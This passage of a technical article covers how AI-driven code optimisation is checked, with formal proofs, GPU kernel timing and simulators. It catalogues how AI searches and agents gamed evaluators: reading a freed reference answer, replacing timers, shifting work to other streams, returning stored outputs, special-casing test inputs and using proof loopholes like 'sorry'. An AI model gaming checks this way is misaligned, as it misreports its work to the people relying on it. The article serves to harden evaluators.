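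Superoptimisation uses such checks in a search for the fastest code that does the same job as a given piece. The idea dates from the 1980s. Earlier systems tried programs in a systematic order, altered them at random or used reinforcement learning, and Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a superoptimiser that uses language models. A typical design combines tests with a solver:

1. Run the candidate on a small set of inputs and reject it if any output differs from the original's.
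2. Pass the remaining candidates to the solver.
3. If the solver finds an input on which the outputs differ, add it to the set, so that later candidates with the same fault fail at step 1.
4. If the solver proves equivalence, measure the candidate's speed.

The designer also has to decide how to count a solver timeout. If it counts as a pass, the search will favour code too complicated for the solver to analyse. Counting it as a failure is safer, but the search will then tend to reject the more radical rewrites, which may include the fastest ones.

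Fast numerical code is also hard to check because it often reorders additions, which can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, while (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) + 1 gives 1. A strict equivalence checker would reject any reordering like this, even where the difference is harmless. When AlphaEvolve rewrote compiler-generated code for attention, the central calculation in most language models, the evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

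In other projects, Novikov and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting what a candidate could change. One search chose only how to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks, so it could change the speed without altering the underlying calculation. Another ranked machines that Google's scheduler had already identified as able to run a job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

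Chip designers routinely use equivalence checking. The usual method matches each register (a small store of bits) in the old circuit with one in the new, then proves that the logic between them computes the same function. This matching fails if the new design moves logic across a register. Trying every input is practical only for small circuits. Two 16-bit numbers have 4.3 billion combinations, but testing every combination of two 32-bit numbers would take almost 600 years at a billion tests a second. Solvers can usually compare 32-bit adders quickly, but they often time out on 32-bit multipliers.

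AlphaEvolve made one such change when it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's chip for AI. Novikov and colleagues write that the chip's designers validated the change and that proposals had to pass "robust verification methods", but don't name the methods. The tools that turn the design into a physical circuit found the same saving independently, so the change was probably simple enough for an equivalence checker to confirm. Some simplifications are correct only because the rest of the chip never sends certain values to the circuit. The engineer has to specify those values in the checker, or it will reject the simplification.

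### From checked cases to a proof

Some claims cover infinitely many cases, so an evaluator cannot test them all. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and one of the 67 problems asks for small Kakeya sets in a finite grid whose coordinates wrap around at a prime number. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such a set for any suitable prime, and the evaluator tested them on many large primes. To cover the remaining primes, Georgiev and colleagues asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to find a formula for the size of the sets and write a proof.

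For one of the three-dimensional constructions, another Google system, AlphaProof, then rewrote the proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose language lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust the system that wrote the proof. AlphaProof succeeded only because the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand, as they did the five-dimensional one.

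In another problem, checking individual cases was not enough. For primes of around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets of numbers that seemed to improve on a known rate of growth. The evaluator had measured each set correctly, but when Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction, they concluded that the improvement came from the sets' relatively small size and would disappear in the long run.

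OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, only some of which come with Lean proofs. For those, Lean's kernel checks the steps of the argument, but a reader still needs to check that the formal theorem and its definitions express what the manuscript claims. For the others, a mathematician has to check the whole argument, since a single wrong step can invalidate the result.

### Programs with proofs

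The same approach works for software. The programmer writes a specification in a formal language, and then supplies a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. In Dafny, a language designed for this, the specification of a sorting routine could be:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]  // ascending
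  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)                        // same items
```

These are the two properties from the earlier Hypothesis test, but Dafny has to prove them for every list. For each loop, the programmer states an invariant, a fact that stays true after every round. For a routine that inserts one item at a time into its place, the invariant is that the items inserted so far are in order and none is missing. Dafny can then cover lists of any length by proving that the invariant holds at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the specification when the loop ends.

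Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, pass most of this work to a solver. When the solver fails, the programmer adds hints, such as intermediate facts. In Lean, the programmer usually writes the proof as instructions that spell out more of the steps.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general-purpose language models can write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task it calls vericoding. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. A model usually had five attempts at each task, and saw the error messages from failed attempts. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but each language had a different set of tasks, so these figures don't cleanly compare the languages. The results date from September 2025, and newer models probably do better.

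Completing a proof for an existing program is easier for models. DafnyBench measures this by removing the hints from verified programs and asking a model to restore them. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the strongest single model in the vericoding study by Bursuc and colleagues. The vericoding study also reports a figure of 96%, which is the share of tasks that at least one of its models solved.

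An optimisation search makes a false reject when it discards a correct program because the proof failed. Some programs are more likely to be falsely rejected than others. Bursuc and colleagues let a model change the program to make the proof easier, which makes sense if any correct program will do. In a search for speed, this could favour simple, slow programs over fast ones that are harder to prove correct. Comparing a fast candidate with a simple verified version may then be more practical than proving the fast one correct from scratch.

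### What a proof leaves open

Bursuc and colleagues present formal verification as a way to create "bug-free software". If the checking software is sound, a proof rules out every difference between the program and its specification, but not errors in the specification itself or in parts of the system that the proof doesn't cover.

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, shows why it matters which parts of a program a proof covers. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported testing it with large numbers of randomly generated programs. It sometimes produced wrong code, but the faults were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The same tests found many errors in ordinary compilers, in the parts corresponding to those that CompCert's proof did cover, so the proof had clearly helped.

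Proof languages also have deliberate loopholes, which let people leave a proof unfinished while they work on something else. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, `assume(false)` makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. Bursuc and colleagues scanned each answer for such tricks, including some they discovered during their experiments, before counting it as a success. An evaluator that checks only whether the verifier reports success would have counted answers that used these tricks as solutions.

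The specification is harder to protect. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost a condition when an AI translated them from another language, and others were missing something because the people who wrote them had left it out. If the sorting specification above lacked its second condition, a search for the fastest program could select one that always returns an empty list, with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

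A condition on the inputs can cause the same trouble if it contradicts itself, because no input satisfies it and every program then meets the specification. Proving that at least one realistic input satisfies the condition rules this out. Trying to verify a few deliberately useless programs can expose a weak specification.

Even a specification that looks complete may allow a very poor program. One task in the benchmark asks for a program that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones. The result must be a valid list of the same kind and equal the sum. A program that counts up to the answer one step at a time would satisfy both conditions, but it could take decades to add two 60-digit binary numbers. A program that pads every answer with a million unnecessary zeros would also satisfy them. An evaluator therefore has to measure speed and memory separately.

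When a search starts from existing code, proving that the new code is equivalent avoids the need for a new specification. But the new code must then reproduce any bugs in the old outputs, and the proof usually covers only outputs. For example, a routine might check a passcode by comparing every character with the stored one. A version that stops at the first difference returns the same answers and runs faster, so it would pass an equivalence check and the search would select it. But its running time reveals how many characters were right, and an attacker can use that to guess the passcode one character at a time.

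## Measuring the speed of optimised code

After a candidate passes the correctness check, the evaluator measures how fast it runs. GPU kernels are short graphics-processor routines that usually perform one step of an AI model. They seem ideal for this kind of evaluation because PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, already contains a trusted version of most such steps. That version can serve as both the reference implementation and the speed baseline. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 kernel-writing tasks, works this way, and many research groups have used it to test or train models. However, both its correctness check and its timer had faults that candidates could exploit.

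### The Sakana AI episode

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search that converted PyTorch code into kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch on common operations. Outsiders could not confirm this. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that they had bypassed the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana apologised and admitted that its search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

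*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) explains how such an exploit works. The evaluator ran the PyTorch reference first and then released the memory that held its answer. The candidate allocated memory for its own output but wrote nothing to it. GPU software often reuses recently released memory without clearing it, so the candidate returned the reference's answer without calculating anything. Overwriting the released memory before the candidate runs would prevent this.

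Sakana had already discarded some early results because the search had reused answers from a PyTorch run. Finding that exploit did not mean that the evaluator was safe. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said the gains were closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter evaluator.

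A very large speedup can still be real. Sakana claimed a 57-fold speedup for multiplying by a diagonal matrix. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a model to write kernels, reports a 64-fold speedup for the same kind of task. The reference code performs a full matrix multiplication, including all the zeros off the diagonal, but scaling each row of the other matrix gives the same answer with far less computation. An evaluator that rejected every speedup above some fixed limit would lose improvements like this one.

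### A procedure for timing

Timing a GPU kernel is awkward because the CPU sends work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so a timer on the CPU would often stop before the kernel had finished. Evaluators therefore put markers before and after the kernel in the GPU's queue of work, which CUDA calls a stream, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each marker.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, present an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models. Their timing procedure guards against most ordinary sources of error:

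1. Start a separate process for each candidate, so that nothing it changes can affect the next one, and stop it after 300 seconds.
2. Run one test at a time on each GPU, with the clock locked at a fixed frequency (1,500 MHz on the B200 chip they used). A GPU otherwise changes its clock speed with heat and power.
3. Run the kernel 10 times as a warm-up, because the first runs often include one-off preparation.
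4. Before every timed run, copy the inputs to new memory addresses and clear the cache, a small fast memory, by overwriting 256 MB. Otherwise the kernel may find its data already in the cache.
5. Time 50 runs, carry out three such trials, and report the mean.

For a kernel that takes a millisecond, the 180 runs take less than a fifth of a second in total. Making the test repeatable also makes it somewhat less realistic. Inside a working model, the previous step may have left the data in the cache, so a kernel could run faster there than in the test.

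Li and colleagues spent far longer on each candidate because noisy timings disrupted their model's training. They gave each candidate its own GPU for 30 minutes and ran it alternately with the reference, in random order. They then divided the measurements into seven groups, discarded the result if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise took the median of the group averages. If a speedup was above 3, or more than twice the previous record, they repeated the measurement on a second GPU and required the two results to agree within 10%. At this rate, 1,000 candidates would take 500 GPU-hours, so it would be better to reserve the long measurement for a search's best candidates.

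### Exploits and their repairs

Careful timing doesn't help if the work happens outside the timed section. When Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on tasks of their own, the researchers' checks rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, as exploits.

| Exploit | Share of submissions | Check that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task specifies | 6.4% | The comparison of outputs allowed too much error | Tighter tolerances |
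| Replacing the timing functions | 3.3% | The timer trusted functions that the candidate could overwrite | Confirm that the functions are the original ones before and after the run |
| Moving work to another stream | 2.5% | The timer covered only the main stream | Forbid extra streams and wait for all work to finish |
| Returning a stored answer | 1.6% | The timed runs repeated inputs that the candidate could recognise by their addresses | Copy the inputs and shift their addresses before every run |
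| Other, such as using background threads or skipping the calculation after one correct run | 0.7% | The timer missed the extra threads, or the correctness check ran only once | Count threads, and repeat the correctness check on new random inputs |

These shares count only the exploits that Lin and colleagues detected. A model judge also reads every submission for patterns that the runtime checks miss, and a person reviews any kernel proposed as a new baseline. Some submissions contained machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer of the source code cannot read.

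Moving work to another stream was a much bigger problem for Li and colleagues. In their first training run, 82 of the 250 kernels did this, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. They changed the timer to wait for every stream the kernel had created. Users on GitHub found another exploit, in which the kernel returned an object that did the calculation only after the timer had stopped, when the evaluator compared it with the reference. The evaluator now accepts only an ordinary block of numbers already in memory. The model also learned to shrink the task, for instance by reducing the number of inputs to process at once.

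An ordinary programming error can have the same effect as an exploit. CUDA can save time by recording a sequence of operations and replaying it later. In one submission to SOL-ExecBench, the kernel's work went to a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording step did the calculation and left the right answer in memory, but the recording was empty. Every timed replay therefore did nothing and took almost no time.

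The evaluator in that case checked the output of one run and timed other runs. Checking a random sample of the timed runs, with fresh inputs, would catch empty replays and stored answers. It would not catch work that ran on another stream and finished before the comparison, so the timer needs a separate fix.

Telling the model not to cheat is a weaker defence. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that returned stored outputs after the first run. The researchers then added rules against such shortcuts to every agent's first prompt, but did not review the kernels' code. Li and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt was not enough to close the stream loophole and that the timer had to change.

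Repairs can also exclude legitimate methods. For example, forbidding extra streams rules out kernels that really run faster by running several operations at once. Lin and colleagues accept this because large calculations usually gain little from extra streams.

### Scoring against the limit of the hardware

A speedup depends on the baseline as much as on the candidate. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CANN Bench*, a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, that a kernel twice as fast as last quarter's library may be only 1.4 times as fast as the library's next version, even though the kernel hasn't changed. They therefore also compare each kernel's running time with the shortest time the hardware allows, as do Lin and colleagues.

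Lin and colleagues derive this limit from the amount of arithmetic a task needs and the amount of data it must move:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the minimum running time. For example, one task multiplies two matrices and adds a third, which requires moving about 126 MB. The B200 chip can move 8 TB a second, so this takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's top rate, so that is the task's minimum running time. A program counts the operations automatically. If an operation is unfamiliar, a language model translates it into a standard notation, and the program tests the translation against the original.

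The score then places the kernel's measured time *T* in relation to this limit and a baseline:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

With a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50) = 0.67. A kernel that equals the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A time of 40 would score 1.25, which is above the maximum and triggers an audit, because either the kernel exploits a fault or the limit is wrong. But the audit catches only exploits that produce a time below the limit. An exploit that produced a false time of 55 would score 0.91 and would not trigger an audit.

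The limit can be too low for any kernel to reach. It assumes the chip always works at its peak rate, but a real chip slows down when it gets hot or draws too much power. The chip's fast memory may also be too small to hold all the data, so the kernel has to fetch some of it twice. Lin and colleagues can adjust the limit for this second effect.

The limit can also be too high, because the program looks at the size of the data and not at its values. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found three KernelBench tasks whose answer is zero for every input. One subtracts a group's average from each number in the group and then averages the results. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, detected this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Its answers were correct, but a limit based on counting the listed operations would make such times look impossible. Someone therefore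 needs to read the kernel before an audit rejects it.

For Huawei's chip, Gao, Pan and colleagues calculate the time needed by each of six units that work in parallel, and look for the division of work that minimises the slowest unit's time. Data movement determined this minimum time in 63% of their 1,060 test cases, so faster arithmetic alone could not reduce it in most cases.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, speedup was a poor guide to how much room for improvement was left. It had almost no correlation (0.10) with distance from the limit, and a kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch but still take more than ten times the minimum time. They also report that their score has a correlation of 0.98 with the share of the gap between PyTorch and the limit that a kernel closes. This adds little support for the score, because when PyTorch is the baseline the score follows from that share,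 *h*, by the formula *S* = 1/(2 − *h*). By this formula, their main result, a median score of 0.732, means that the agents typically closed about 63% of the gap.

The score still depends partly on software, since NVIDIA keeps the scoring baselines private and may replace them with faster ones. If the baseline time in the example fell from 100 to 80, the score of the kernel that takes 75 would drop from 0.67 to 0.55. Scores are therefore comparable only within one release of the benchmark.

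### A realistic baseline and hidden inputs

Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford repeated the KernelBench test in 2026 with seven recent models. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. Under the usual procedure, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. With a more realistic baseline and hidden inputs, the figure fell to 0.88, so its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch. The other six models did worse. These averages are geometric means, so a kernel twice as fast as PyTorch and another half as fast cancel out.

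The clearest exploit involved ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench drew its test inputs at random between 0 and 1, so none were negative. If an input had the dimensions used in the test, GPT-5.5's kernel returned it unchanged, and the evaluator reported a 374-fold speedup. For any other dimensions, the kernel computed ReLU properly. Neither more inputs from the same range nor inputs of other sizes would have exposed this.

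Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the sizes fixed and changed the values. Every kernel had to handle the original inputs and the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The ReLU kernel failed on the negative inputs. With fixed sizes, a model could still write code for particular dimensions, which is a normal way to make a kernel fast.

The baseline change concerned TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA chips multiply 32-bit numbers faster by dropping some precision. PyTorch users can turn it on with a single setting, but the usual KernelBench baseline leaves it off. A kernel could therefore appear much faster than PyTorch just by switching on TF32.

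The baseline accounted for most of the drop on tasks that chain several operations, often including a matrix multiplication. GPT-5.5's average on these tasks fell from 1.67 to 0.88 with the new baseline, and the hidden inputs lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations such as ReLU, the hidden inputs lowered its average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Across all 250 tasks, the baseline alone made a large difference to at least one model's result on 21.2%, and the hidden inputs alone exposed at least one faulty kernel on 11.6%. Both happened on 2.4%.

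The new baseline is also somewhat unfair to the models' kernels. The models received the standard KernelBench prompt, and Zhang and colleagues changed the baseline without requesting new kernels. A kernel that kept full 32-bit precision was therefore compared with a PyTorch version that used lower precision. In SOL-ExecBench, by contrast, using less precise arithmetic than the task specifies can count as an exploit. The task has to state which precision is acceptable, and the candidate and baseline should follow the same rule.

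A further test in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, avoided this mismatch. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the chained tasks, but only 0.90 on single operations. Even in the stricter 32-bit test, it beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks. A team could keep PyTorch wherever the new kernel was slower, so an average of 0.88 understates the kernels' value.

The study also gave each model a single turn, with no compiler errors or timings to learn from. Its figures therefore don't predict the results of a search, which would probably find faster kernels. Zhang and colleagues warn that feedback could also help a model exploit the tests, for instance by revealing which hidden inputs a kernel had failed.

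Zhang and colleagues use hidden inputs to test only correctness, and still measure speed on the original inputs. One task is to compute running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. When all the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the product soon becomes too small for the computer to store and rounds to zero. GPT-5.5's kernel filled the output with zeros beforehand and stopped computing once the product reached zero, for a speedup of 4.3. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hack, but the kernel gives correct answers for any ordinary finite inputs. Overfitting is a better description, because the kernel would have to compute the whole row if the product never reached zero. Timing the finalists on several kinds of data would show how much of the speedup remains.

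### How much rounding error to allow

Two correct kernels can give slightly different answers because they add numbers in a different order. In 32-bit arithmetic, each addition can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Random errors partly cancel, so the total error for *N* additions grows roughly with √*N*. For a million additions it is about 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and the combined error from several such steps in a row can exceed KernelBench's tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Zhang and colleagues therefore raised the tolerance to 10<sup>−3</sup>.

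The choice of tolerance decides whether GPT-5.5 appears faster or slower than PyTorch on single operations. With the looser tolerance, it solved 99% of these tasks at an average speedup of 0.90. With the stricter one, it solved 83% at an average of 1.25. The average rose only because the stricter tolerance excluded tasks with long sums, on which the kernels were mostly slow. False rejects can therefore inflate a measured speedup.

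A loose tolerance lets wrong answers pass, especially when a task reduces many numbers to one. Kimi K2.6, another model in the study, wrote a kernel that matched about a billion predictions with the wrong targets and averaged the errors. The average hardly changed with random data, so the kernel passed all four kinds of input with a speedup of 8.3. A small input with very different rows and columns would expose this mistake. Li and colleagues found that stored answers also passed occasionally, because the old output was close enough to the new one.

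Tests on easy inputs can also miss a numerically unstable method. One of GPT-5.5's kernels computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The formula is algebraically correct, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers can lose most of the accurate digits. The error stayed below 10<sup>−4</sup> on the original inputs and reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

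Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the tolerance it needs, and add a margin of 25%, rather than using one tolerance for everything. Gao, Pan and colleagues calculate the right answer in 64-bit arithmetic and set error limits for each number format. For 32-bit numbers, the average relative error must stay below about 0.012% and the largest below about 0.12%.

Relative error is misleading near zero, where returning 0.000002 instead of 0.000001 counts as an error of about 100%. For such values, Gao, Pan and colleagues count the errors that exceed a small absolute size, and allow the kernel at most twice as many as an ordinary processor produces using the same number format. This separates mistakes in the kernel from errors the format makes unavoidable.

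### Memory as a hidden cost

A kernel can sometimes run faster by keeping extra copies of its data, and an evaluator that measures only time won't detect the extra memory use. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. On single operations, 82% of tasks had a kernel that saved memory, but on complete models only 36% did. Using more memory doesn't always make a kernel faster. A kernel by Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a model's weights to avoid rearranging them later, although NVIDIA's library already did that rearranging efficiently. The kernel used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at about a quarter of the speed.

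A kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory may not fit on the chip alongside the rest of the model. The simplest safeguard is to reject any candidate whose peak memory exceeds a set limit. If the team would accept some extra memory use for a large enough speedup, the evaluator can report speed and memory as separate scores.

### Timing the whole system

A kernel that is faster in isolation may make little difference to the program that uses it. If the kernel takes up a share *s* of the running time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

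$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Doubling the speed of a kernel makes the program about 5% faster if the kernel takes 10% of the program's running time, but only 1% faster if it takes 2%.

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured speed in the whole program. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote kernels in Triton, a simpler language than CUDA. Each kernel went into the original system, which then had to pass its unit tests, keep the AI model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and respond at least 98% as fast as before.

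On average, 43% of the kernels passed all the unit tests, but only 19% met every condition. Among those that passed the unit tests, 48% kept the model's accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large a drop in accuracy counts as a loss. If the rule allows no drop, about half of a set of equally good kernels would fail by chance. The whole-system speedups were close to 1, which means the system ran about as fast as it did with the baseline, code that expert developers had written and reviewed for the same task.

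Huang and colleagues argue that whole-system timing is hard to exploit because any improvement it shows is real. Their argument holds for tricks that only fool the timer, such as moving work to another stream. But a kernel that skips part of its calculation does make the system faster, so only the accuracy test can catch it.

Whole-system tests are also slow and can miss small gains. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 2% of the running time saves 1%, and Huang and colleagues' timings varied by about that much between runs. It therefore makes sense to time kernels alone during the search, which makes small improvements visible, and then to test the few best ones in the full system before replacing the existing code.

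## Scoring systems algorithms in simulators and on recorded workloads

An evaluator can time a kernel by running it on the chip it is meant for. A scheduler, cache or load balancer is harder to score because its performance depends on the requests or jobs that arrive. A live system can't repeat the same workload for every candidate, so evaluators usually use a simulator, a program that imitates the relevant parts of the system. They feed it recorded workloads, known as traces, and compute a metric such as cost or delay.

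A cache, for example, keeps copies of some objects in fast memory, and when it is full, an eviction rule decides which one to drop. Suppose it holds two objects and the trace consists of requests for A, B, A, C and A. A rule that drops the object that arrived first will drop A to make room for C and miss the last request, so it finds one of the five requests in the cache. A rule that drops the least recently used object will drop B instead, and finds two. If the last request is for B, the ranking reverses.

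The ranking of algorithms also varies between real traces. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2027; first released December 2025) tested 17 eviction algorithms on 106 traces, and none was the best on even half of them.

### What the simulators measure

Cheng and colleagues applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to 11 systems problems. They mostly used simulators because a real system's code is often too large for a language model's prompt, and a simulator can run orders of magnitude faster. Four of their evaluators show how small these can be:

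| Problem | Simulator | Workloads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading parts of an AI model across GPUs | 168 lines of PyTorch | Load changes based on two sets of prompts | Half load balance, half speed of the balancing routine |
| Renting cheap cloud machines for jobs with deadlines | Taken from a published paper | 30% of the traces during the search, all of them at the end | Average saving, if every job meets its deadline |
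| Reordering a table so that a language model can reuse earlier work | About 200 lines of Python | Five datasets | Half cache hit rate, half speed of the reordering |
| Ordering database transactions | Python program in which every operation takes one unit of time | Five benchmarks with 500 transactions each | Total time to finish |

When a score combines two goals, the formula decides how much of one the search may give up for the other. For the table problem, the score was

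$$0.5 \times \text{hit rate} + \frac{0.5}{1 + \text{running time}}$$

If time is measured in seconds, cutting the running time from 9 seconds to 3 adds 0.075 to the score. The search would therefore accept this speedup even if the hit rate fell by almost 15 percentage points. That could raise the total cost, because a lower hit rate means more work for the language model, which is the main expense. Cheng and colleagues also had trouble deciding how to weigh load balance against speed. They suggest that future systems could learn the weights by asking researchers to choose between pairs of solutions.

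### Advice on building the evaluator

Cheng and colleagues want an evaluator to have fidelity, meaning it reproduces the behaviour that matters for the problem. The detail this requires depends partly on what the candidates may try. The transaction simulator assumes that all operations take the same time. This is enough to compare orderings by how often transactions block one another, but a candidate can't score better by handling slow operations differently.

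The workloads also need to vary. When Cheng and colleagues scored cloud-rental rules on a single pattern of machine availability, the resulting rule did worse on other patterns. A team that will serve only one kind of workload can reasonably specialise, but it still needs traces from different days to check whether a rule has merely fitted one recording.

Evaluation should be fast and repeatable, which for a database can mean restoring a saved copy after each test. Cheng and colleagues recommend evaluating in stages (a cascade), starting with a rough cost model and moving through more detailed simulators and an emulator to the real system. For a network, an early stage might simulate whole connections and a later one individual packets.

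They also suggest using OpenEvolve to refine a simulator until its results match the real system's. Comparing the two on several very different algorithms would be wise, because a simulator adjusted to match only the current scheduler may be wrong about schedulers that use the machines differently, which a search is likely to produce.

### Results in simulators

The first row of the table concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Heavily used experts can overload their GPUs, so the serving system copies them and spreads the copies across GPUs. DeepSeek's open-source routine took about 540 milliseconds to do this, and an unpublished version from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds. The evolved routine took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well.

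Cheng and colleagues report this as a 5.0-fold speedup over the laboratory's version, although their summary table lists a twofold speedup. Much of the gain came from replacing loops with operations on whole arrays. The routine also assigns experts to GPUs in order of load in a zigzag pattern, first from left to right and then from right to left. The laboratory's version used the same pattern, but it was not public, so the language models had probably not seen it in training.

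The second problem involves spot instances, spare cloud machines that typically cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can be taken back by the provider at any time. Each switch between machines adds setup time. The best published rule, Uniform Progress, is designed to keep a job moving at a steady pace. When the job is behind schedule, the rule takes any available spot machine, even one that may soon disappear, so the job can lose much of its time to switching. The evolved rule tracks recent availability and waits for a stable machine if the deadline allows. It saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average and up to 16.7% more on individual traces, while meeting every deadline. The final test included the 30% of traces used in the search, so it was not fully held out.

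Another evolved rule, which could choose among several cloud regions, cut costs by 26% compared with an adaptation of Uniform Progress. Nobody had published a rule for the multi-region problem, so this baseline was probably easier to beat.

The search was less successful at ordering transactions. When the algorithm had to run in time proportional to the number of transactions, without knowing their exact operations in advance, the search only rediscovered the best published method, which the models may have seen in training. Without these limits, it found an algorithm whose ordering finished 34% sooner (20% in the summary table), but the algorithm's own running time grows with the square of the number of transactions.

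### AlphaEvolve's scheduler at Google

AlphaEvolve's work on Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, went from a simulator into production. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if it has processors to spare, so those processors are stranded. Novikov and colleagues looked for a formula that ranks the machines available for a job so as to strand less capacity. AlphaEvolve started from the formula already in use and found this one:

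$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the processing power the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* is the same ratio for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 2.5 processors and 80 GB free has *c* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.1 and scores about −9. Placing the job on the second machine would leave half a processor and 72 GB free, and few jobs could use that memory. The last two terms of the formula penalise such mismatches.

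Several checks came before and after the release:

1. During the search, a simulator scored candidates on historical snapshots of jobs and machines across Google's data centres.
2. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not seen.
3. It did better than the existing formula, so Google introduced it on all its machines.
4. Measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results. On average the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, or the capacity of 700 machines in every 100,000.

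The formula ranks only the machines that Borg has already identified as suitable. It takes a few arithmetic operations per machine, and an engineer can read it in a minute. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because it was easier to understand and debug. The 0.7% is Google's own figure, and a formula tuned to Google's mix of jobs may not help elsewhere.

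Dwivedula and colleagues ran a similar, smaller test. They evolved rules for moving data between fast and slow memory, using an emulator made by slowing part of an ordinary server's memory. On real hardware, one rule beat ARMS, an existing system, by 14.2% on the program used in the search and matched it on three others. Another rule reached only 96% of ARMS's performance on the program it had evolved on, so a good result in the emulator did not always carry over to real hardware.

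### Searching for workloads on which the new program is worse

Many evolved programs are far more complicated than Google's formula. The original placement rule in Prism, a system that places language models on GPUs, takes 45 lines of code, while a version evolved with the Engram framework takes 456. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, built a tool that looks for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the program it came from. The tool uses the original program as the reference implementation and compares correctness, time, memory and solution quality.

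The tool, AIChilles, works as follows:

1. A parser collects the workload settings from the evaluator's code, and a language model works out which combinations are valid. In Prism, for instance, every model must fit on one GPU. AIChilles checks the resulting workload generator by running the original program on its output.
2. Four AI agents, one for each kind of regression, alter workloads to make the evolved program do worse than the original. AIChilles runs both programs to confirm each case, so the agents don't decide what counts.
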